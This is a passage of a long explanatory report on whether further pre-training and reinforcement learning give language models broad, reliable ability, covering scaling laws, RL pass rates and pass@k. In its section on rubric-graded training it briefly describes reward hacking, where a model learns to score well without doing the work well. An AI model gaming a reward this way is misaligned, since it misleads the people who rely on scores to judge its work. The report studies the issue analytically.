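# Does More Training Give AI Models Reliable General Ability, or Do the Gains Level Off?

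## The question, and how AI models are trained

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code, calculate, and answer questions. Developers improve them mainly by training them further. Researchers disagree about whether further training will produce systems that reliably do many kinds of professional work, or whether the gains will level off or stay close to the tasks that developers trained and tested for. Forecasts of how much work AI will take over depend on the answer.

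The scores of GPT-6 Astra, a model the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, show why the question is hard to settle. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test OpenAI classifies as professional work, and 40.9% on an internal set of data science tasks.

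These figures are OpenAI's own, and each is the best result at any effort setting. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, discloses in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in its top tier. More importantly, the three percentages come from different tests with no common scale. A score of 41% may mean that the model is poor at office work, or only that the test's designers chose hard tasks and marked them strictly. The AutomationBench score had also risen from the 18.1% achieved by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so the rise could reflect general ability, practice at that sort of work, or both.

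The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls an AI system's abilities "jagged" when the system excels at difficult tests but fails at some basic tasks.

### Models and agents

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers (its weights, or parameters) arranged in layers that transform an input into an output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this process can produce a legal memo, a proof or a working program.

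An AI agent is a model connected to tools. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, might supply a web browser, a folder of files and a place to keep notes. If a user asks for a summary of last quarter's invoices, the model writes a request to open the folder. The harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. The same model can do better or worse at a job depending on its tools and memory, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness.

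### The stages of training

Training means adjusting the weights. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and compare its predictions with what came next. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text is "the invoice is due in thirty" and the next word is "days", a model that gave "days" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and adjusts it accordingly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model learns some grammar and bookkeeping without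 being given the rules, because they help it predict text. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to the computation, data and parameters used in its training.

The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has learned only to continue text. Given a customer's question, it may well continue with three more questions, like a web page of frequently asked questions. All training after this point is called post-training.

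Fine-tuning on examples usually comes first. The computation is much the same as before, but the text is a far smaller, more carefully chosen set of requests paired with good responses. The model learns what a helpful answer looks like and, if the examples come from one field, more about that field. The method is limited by the need for a person or another model to produce the good responses.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require them. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common version, the scores reflect human preferences between responses. In another, a program scores attempts automatically by comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer, or by running code against a set of tests. In a widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, say eight. If three attempts pass,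 the algorithm makes the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other five less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. The method also requires a checkable right answer, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out.

This requirement divides tasks into two kinds. A program can check the result of a verifiable task, but only an expert, or a long wait for the outcome, can show whether a judgement task was done well. A single project may contain both. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how a team used coding agents to rewrite STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to their places in a genome. To test the rewrite, the team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 fragments from yeast cells and compared the outputs. This comparison can verify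 that the outputs agree, but whether an analysis that relies on them is sound biology remains a matter of judgement.

Developers can still train on judgement tasks if they write down what a good answer contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the procedure. Each request comes with its own list of criteria, or rubric, and each criterion has a weight, positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. A second language model reads the answer and decides, yes or no, whether each criterion holds. The reward is then

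(weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) ÷ (sum of all weights),

with the minus signs dropped. Take an invented rubric for a legal memo: it names the governing statute (5), it states the filing deadline (3), it cites a case that does not exist (−4). A memo that names the statute, omits the deadline and invents nothing earns (5 + 0 + 4) ÷ 12, or 0.75. The same memo with an invented case earns 5 ÷ 12, about 0.42. Real rubrics are somewhat longer; in a data set that *Autorubric* (2026) uses, experts supplied about seven criteria per request.

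Grading of this sort is expensive. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that training needs repeated grading, often by a commercial model or a local one with at least seven billion parameters. A deeper problem is that the task still requires judgement, and training optimizes a reward that only stands in for an expert's opinion. Where the rubric leaves something out or the grading model errs, the model being trained can learn to score well without doing the work well.

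Developers do much of post-training one field at a time. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes how a laboratory that wants a model to handle a niche in healthcare or finance finds or generates data for it and then cleans that data. For a skill such as using a web browser, developers build simulated environments, or "RL gyms", in which the model practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng considers language models far more general than earlier techniques but far less general than people.

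### Computation at the time of answering

A model's weights stay fixed after training ends, as the news site Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. An agent may keep notes on a job, but doing the job does not change the model the way a month in the office changes a new employee. Developers can update the weights later by training the model further.

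A model with fixed weights can still give better answers if the developer uses more computation for each one. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and may try several approaches. Many models now have a setting that controls how much of this they do. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), when OpenAI compared its newer GPT-6.2 Astra with competitor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it ran Astra at a setting named "xhigh" and used a result for Fable at its maximum setting.

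So a higher score may come from more training, more computation per answer, or a better harness. These causes can't always be separated, because models also learn through RL to make good use of a long chain of thought. "More training" is ambiguous too, since gains from pre-training could level off while gains from RL on verifiable tasks continued. A claim that AI has hit a plateau therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of training and the measure.

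### Three questions that can have different answers

The general question contains three narrower ones. The first is whether performance keeps rising with more training or reaches a plateau, where further training of a given kind improves a stated measure little or not at all. The second is whether the gains transfer, meaning that training on some tasks improves performance on tasks not included in the training. The third is whether the model is reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently and predictably on the tasks it can do.

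A single score can hide how reliable a model is. A model that solves every problem on a test half the time and a model that solves half the problems every time both average 50%. A manager could give the second model the problems it can solve and not check its work, but somebody would have to check everything the first model does.

Suppose that performance keeps rising, but the gains do not transfer to other tasks and the models still fail unpredictably. Every new model breaks records in mathematics and programming, where its developers have trained it hardest. But an insurance office that buys it finds that claims handling has barely improved since the year before, because nobody built a practice environment for it. On the tasks that did improve, the model gets nine files in ten right, but a clerk still reads all ten because nothing shows which one is wrong. The developers can extend the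 model's range, but each extension requires new data and new environments, so automation spreads about as fast as they can build them.

The reverse is just as conceivable. Further training might stop helping on the hardest problems, while the skills a model already has carry over to many tasks and work reliably. Its scores in research mathematics would stay flat for years. The insurance office could still give the model its claims, and later its correspondence and monthly accounts, without training it specially for any of them and with only occasional checks. Newspapers would report a plateau, but office employment might change more than in the scenario where models keep breaking records.

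There are also mixed cases. A model with broad but unpredictable skill is a useful assistant for someone who can spot its mistakes, but a poor replacement for that person. A model that is dependable within a fixed range of tasks and useless outside it would resemble ordinary business software, which firms have been fitting into their work for decades.

### Professional tasks and forecasts of automation

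A professional task is work that an employer or client would pay a trained person to do. IBTimes UK mentions several that now appear in tests of AI models: building a valuation workbook, drafting an investment memo, using expenditure reports to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, and finding and applying the relevant facts from several legal documents. The worker usually has to decide which material matters before starting the part that resembles an exam question.

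Such tasks vary within occupations as well as between them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how the company's own researchers use agents, sorts the work with a scheme that Epoch AI modelled on O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying occupations. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A model could be excellent at building and running but of little use in deciding what to work on.

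This unevenness matters a great deal for forecasts. OpenAI observes that as automation proceeds, the least automatable tasks take up a larger share of people's effort and become the bottleneck. In an invented example, a model does eight hours of a ten-hour job ten times faster, so the job takes 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the model did those eight hours of work instantly, the speed-up would be only 5. If someone has to spend an hour checking the output for errors, the 3.6 falls to about 2.6. To get much further, the model has to do the remaining two hours of work, which depends on transfer if nobody has trained it for those tasks, or become reliable enough that nobody needs to check its output.

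The boldest forecasts depend most on the answer to this question. They envisage AI systems that automate AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence for this prospect comes from narrow tasks with easily verified results, whereas researchers often have to test an idea for some time before they know whether it works, and abandon it if it doesn't. Forecasters who extrapolate from the narrow tasks assume either that ability at them will carry over to open-ended tasks or that developers will find a way to train for those directly.

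## Whether more pre-training still helps

A claim that gains have leveled off is testable only if it specifies the kind of training, the measure, the amount of further training, and how small a gain would count as a plateau. "AI has stopped improving" is too vague to test, but researchers can test the claim that ten times the computation would lower the loss by less than 0.01.

People often say gains have levelled off when something else has happened. With diminishing returns, each additional unit of training brings a smaller gain than the one before it, but the gains continue. In a stall, gains stop because of a fault in the method or the data and resume once developers find it. Sometimes the curve ends without levelling off because nobody can afford to train the next model or there isn't enough text to train it on.

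Outsiders can rarely tell a stall, a shortage and a true plateau apart, since any of them may result in a model that arrives late or disappoints. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because a stall may end as soon as next month and money or new sources of text can fix a shortage, but more money or text wouldn't help on a true plateau.

### How loss falls as training grows

The best-known scaling law for pre-training comes from a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

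L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure whether an invoice will be due in thirty days or sixty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both the model size and the amount of text quadruples the computation.

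Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. Developers who had kept enlarging their models according to the earlier advice would have seen disappointing gains, and might well have concluded that the benefits of pre-training were leveling off when the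 problem was too little text for the size of the model.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its authors later confirmed. Its constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20:

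L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that the precision the original team claimed for one exponent would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms, from a more exact reading of the same chart, that the precision was overstated and that the margin of uncertainty should be over forty times wider. Neither check overturns the advice to increase model size and the amount of training text together.

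For a model of Chinchilla's size the corrected formula gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, a loss of about 1.974. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324, or about 1.886. The computation has risen a hundredfold and the loss has fallen by 4%. In terms of probability, the model used to give the correct token about 13.9% on (geometric) average and now gives it about 15.2%. An ideal predictor would manage 16.2%. Repeating the step produces this:

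| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.030 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.831 | 0.013 |

The successive gains are about 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02. Plotted against computation on ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then runs almost level, which most people would call a plateau. If we subtract E, the unavoidable loss, and use logarithmic axes, the same four points fall on a nearly straight line, because each step removes about 56% of the remaining avoidable loss. Under the formula, the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Whether a gain of 0.02 is worth a hundredfold increase in computation depends on how much it improves what the model can do.

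The straight line also depends on knowing E, the loss floor, which nobody can observe. The original fit put it at 1.693 and the corrected one at 1.817. With the original constants, the tenfold larger model in the example reaches a loss of 1.806, which is below the corrected floor. Both fits describe the same experiments, so the losses measured to date provide little evidence of where the floor lies.

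The constants were also fitted to one body of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to runs on a different collection of web pages and gets an E of about 1.87. The lower rows of the table are far outside the range of the experiments Hoffmann and colleagues ran. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula, when fitted to small runs, predicts the loss of larger ones poorly, and that the errors grow with the gap in computation.

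### Why lower loss does not fix the gain on a task

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and any one job depends on a small share of those tokens. Suppose that predicting one token in a thousand requires knowing how contracts work, and that a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 0.2 to 0.9. The model would be far more useful to a law firm, but the average loss would fall by only about 0.0015, too little to notice. Better predictions of names, dates and web-page boilerplate could lower the loss much more without helping the firm.

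The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look sudden. Around 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored nothing and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these jumps to the scoring method. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, instead of all or nothing, performance improved steadily with model size.

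If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces a perfect answer 11% of the time, assuming for simplicity that errors are independent. At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a leap in the score. The leap can reflect a real gain when a task requires every token to be right. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for that task.

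Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines. The score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model raises its probability for the correct option from 0.30 to 0.40, but also raises its probability for one wrong option from 0.35 to 0.45, it still gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which the loss formula does not cover.

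Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) checked how often the forecasts work by reexamining published results for many tasks. Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models improved at predicting text. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. The models were mostly small research ones, so the percentage may not hold for commercial systems. Still, the finding weakens an assumption that both sides in the plateau debate tend to make, that changes in loss show whether a model is getting better at practical work. A model's handling of insurance claims could stall while its loss falls steadily, or improve while its loss barely changes.

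### The wall of late 2024 and what followed

In late 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* lists several different kinds of reasons given for this. Expensive training runs had brought disappointing results, which could mean a plateau, a stall or ordinary diminishing returns. Companies had also nearly run out of text written by people, and energy shortages had delayed training. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, came closest to claiming a plateau when she told Tech Brew of "a sort of saturated performance at the pre-training level", but she saw plenty of room for improvement in post-training.

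One of the models in those stories was Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and described as its largest yet. It is a fairly good test of pre-training because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, compares it with the older GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 53.6% to 71.4%. On a high-school mathematics competition it rose from 9.3% to 36.7%, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 30.7% to 38.0%.

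These results indicate that more pre-training still helps. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 87.3% on the same mathematics competition, and GPT-4.5 cost developers thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July. The larger pre-training run had brought broad gains, but it was a poor buy because training models to reason was a cheaper way to get bigger gains on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI also changed its post-training, so even the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o does not perfectly isolate the effect of pre-training.

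The best-known claim that scaling had ended came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. In November 2024 he told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued and that the "age of scaling" was over. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this age had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field had returned to an age of research, but with bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models. This is a weaker claim than saying that results have plateaued, and it is compatible with the table above.

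The same month, Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, a senior researcher on the project who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper with Hoffmann, credited better pre-training as well as better post-training. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen, and that he saw no sign of a limit. Vinyals was promoting a product, while Sutskever's laboratory has far less computing power than Google and a stake in the view that ideas now matter more. Neither man published loss curves that would let others check his claims.

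The main difficulty with all the evidence since 2025 is that leading developers disclose too little about training. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have hardly grown since 2022, but the report suggests that the missing figures hide real growth.

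Smaller models wouldn't show that scaling had failed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, so it may train a smaller one on far more text per parameter to save money on every answer.

Test scores have kept rising. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* relays the survey's finding that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", with scores on SWE-bench Verified going from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. However, an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of that test's problems in training. Even without that exposure, the scores would reflect reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering, as well as pre-training. They are therefore strong evidence against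 a plateau in AI as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the gains from pre-training have continued.

### The limits of text and money

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its latest findings on 10 November 2026. The first of the panel's 12 main conclusions is that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and computation done when a model answers. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and the computation for leading models too expensive, and expects smarter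 algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

The panel describes a shortage of good text, and these conclusions don't imply that a larger training run would fail to help if there were enough of it. The panel also doesn't expect AI in general to slow down. Its last conclusion is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. This is consistent with the acceleration described in the AI Index, because total output can keep growing while one input runs short.

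Public human text is running short, though it is uncertain when it will run out. Epoch AI has projected that developers could use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, and in 2024 it estimated that stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI reports that leading models already train on tens of trillions. In the table above, the text required in the third row is nearly half of the stock, and the text required in the fourth is more than four times the stock.

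The formula also predicts that the gains from making models larger will level off if the text runs out. With the text fixed at 14 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.0324 however many parameters the developer adds, so the loss can never fall below about 1.850. That is only about 0.03 above the ideal, but for the reasons already given, nobody can say how much that 0.03 matters in legal or medical work.

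Developers can reuse text, although Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model never sees the same passage twice. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, but that with many more passes, the benefit of extra computation eventually vanishes. Developers can also license text that isn't public, as Amazon did with The New York Times's articles in May 2025. The open web is becoming a worse source because, by one estimate that Stanford HAI cites, AI systems have produced over half of newly published online content since the start of 2025.

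The more ambitious reply is to have models write the training text, but the AI Index is cautious about this. Earlier research had found that models can deteriorate when synthetic text replaces real text, and later work found that they don't if enough real text stays in the mix. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes five- or tenfold, but so far the finished model has been no better than one trained on real text alone. Models trained entirely on synthetic text have done well only when they were small or had a narrow task. Stanford HAI finds the case for synthetic data much stronger in post-training, including in reinforcement learning.

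Computation sets a slower limit. According to the AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, which is one row of the table, takes almost four years if pre-training keeps its share of the chips, which are also needed for reinforcement learning and for serving users.

Better methods can make up part of the difference. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Careful selection of text also helps. The AI Index gives the example of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers removed duplicates and favoured high-quality text instead of collecting as much as possible. One version has about 32 billion parameters, against 3 trillion for xAI's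 Grok 4, and the AI Index calls the two comparable on several tests. That seems generous, since Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7% on the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition it charts. Olmo 3's score is still remarkable for such a small model, but the choice of text doesn't explain all of it, because reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks such as competition mathematics.

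## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps helping

While doubts grew about pre-training, developers put much more computation into reinforcement learning (RL). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The gains in mathematics and programming were large, but some researchers expect them to run out soon, either because RL only brings out what a model learned in pre-training or because more of it will cost too much.

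### One round of training

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, describe a typical setup. Each round starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each, 768 in all, and an answer can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a solution. A program compares only the final result with the known one. The reward is +1 for a correct result and −1 for an incorrect one.

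The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to the same problem from each answer's reward. Researchers call the difference the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If 15 are right, each right answer gets only +0.125 and the single wrong one gets −1.875. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Most versions also limit how much one round can change the model. The adjusted model then answers another 48 problems, and the cycle repeats, more than 7,000 times in the longest runs.

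The model learns only from answers it writes itself. If it never tries the substitution that would solve a problem, no reward can make that substitution more likely. The reward also applies to the whole answer, so when an answer with a faulty step happens to be correct, training makes the faulty step more likely along with the sound ones.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

To find out how performance grows with computation, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of those 16 times after every 100 rounds. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour, and the largest single run took 100,000. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

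R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with computation C, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that R approaches as training continues. Cmid is the computation at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented case with R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60 and B = 1, the fraction is 1/2 and the pass rate is 0.40 when C equals Cmid. With ten times as much computation, the fraction is 1/1.1 and the pass rate is about 0.56. With a hundred times as much, the fraction is 1/1.01 and the pass rate is about 0.60. The first tenfold increase beyond Cmid therefore adds 16 percentage points, the next adds 3, and another would add less than half a point, so the gains in pass rate level off.

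When the team fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, it predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the full run leveled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind used for pre-training, fitted to the same data, implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The team estimated from repeated runs that the ceilings are accurate to within about 0.02.

### Why the ceiling moves

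The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and even then A depends on the details of the method. The chips that generated the answers and the chips that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who saw results level off before this change could easily have mistaken the numerical fault for the limit of reinforcement learning.

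Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling too. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a far higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one and outperformed it with a sixth of the RL computation. The ceiling therefore depends on the combination of model, method and problems.

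Developers may not keep finding ways to raise the performance ceiling. Several popular refinements that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly helped the model reach about the same ceiling sooner. The curve also shows performance on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test than unfamiliar work. In runs that used few problems per round, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

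The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten somewhere. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided this limit by using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by who beats whom. The Google DeepMind team trained agents on two video games and compared their scores on the same set of levels. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage outscores one trained with a tenth of the computation about four times in five. The trend let the team predict the results of runs with up to a hundred times more computation, while the average game score was much harder to predict.

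These agents weren't language models and learned their games from scratch, so their results are only indirect evidence about systems like o3. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with the computing budget.

### New ability or more frequent success

Even if the pass rate keeps rising, the model may not be learning to do anything new. It may only be succeeding more often at problems it could already solve now and then. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

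pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, but it indicates that the model can produce a correct answer.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

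*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

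The group, based at Tsinghua University, also followed one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores in percent:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
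| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model could solve 23. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning methods can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

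The results in the table are less dramatic than that conclusion. After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain on new problems and lost less than a point of pass@256. Three of the six algorithms the group compared left pass@256 on the new problems level with the base model's or slightly above it. The clear losses came later in training. By step 450, at 128 problems a step, the model had been through the same 2,000 problems nearly 29 times.

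One reply was to train for longer and on more kinds of problem. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The ProRL team reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model, and the small model rivaled larger ones on some benchmarks. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that the ProRL team also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

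Wen and colleagues object to this measure because a base model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a thousand attempts give it many chances to do so. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024. They also argue mathematically that rewarding correct answers alone will, on average, make correct reasoning more frequent, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

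Luck probably explains part of the earlier result but not all of it. Wen and colleagues judged the reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model and some manual checks, and a model like that may mark down a base model's untidy but valid work. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by hand, and they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

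### How training narrows what a model can solve

Research in 2026 has explained much of the fall in pass@k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from the formula above in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance is 1/8, and its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still push the model towards the kind of solution it already produces most often, and away from rarer kinds that other problems need.

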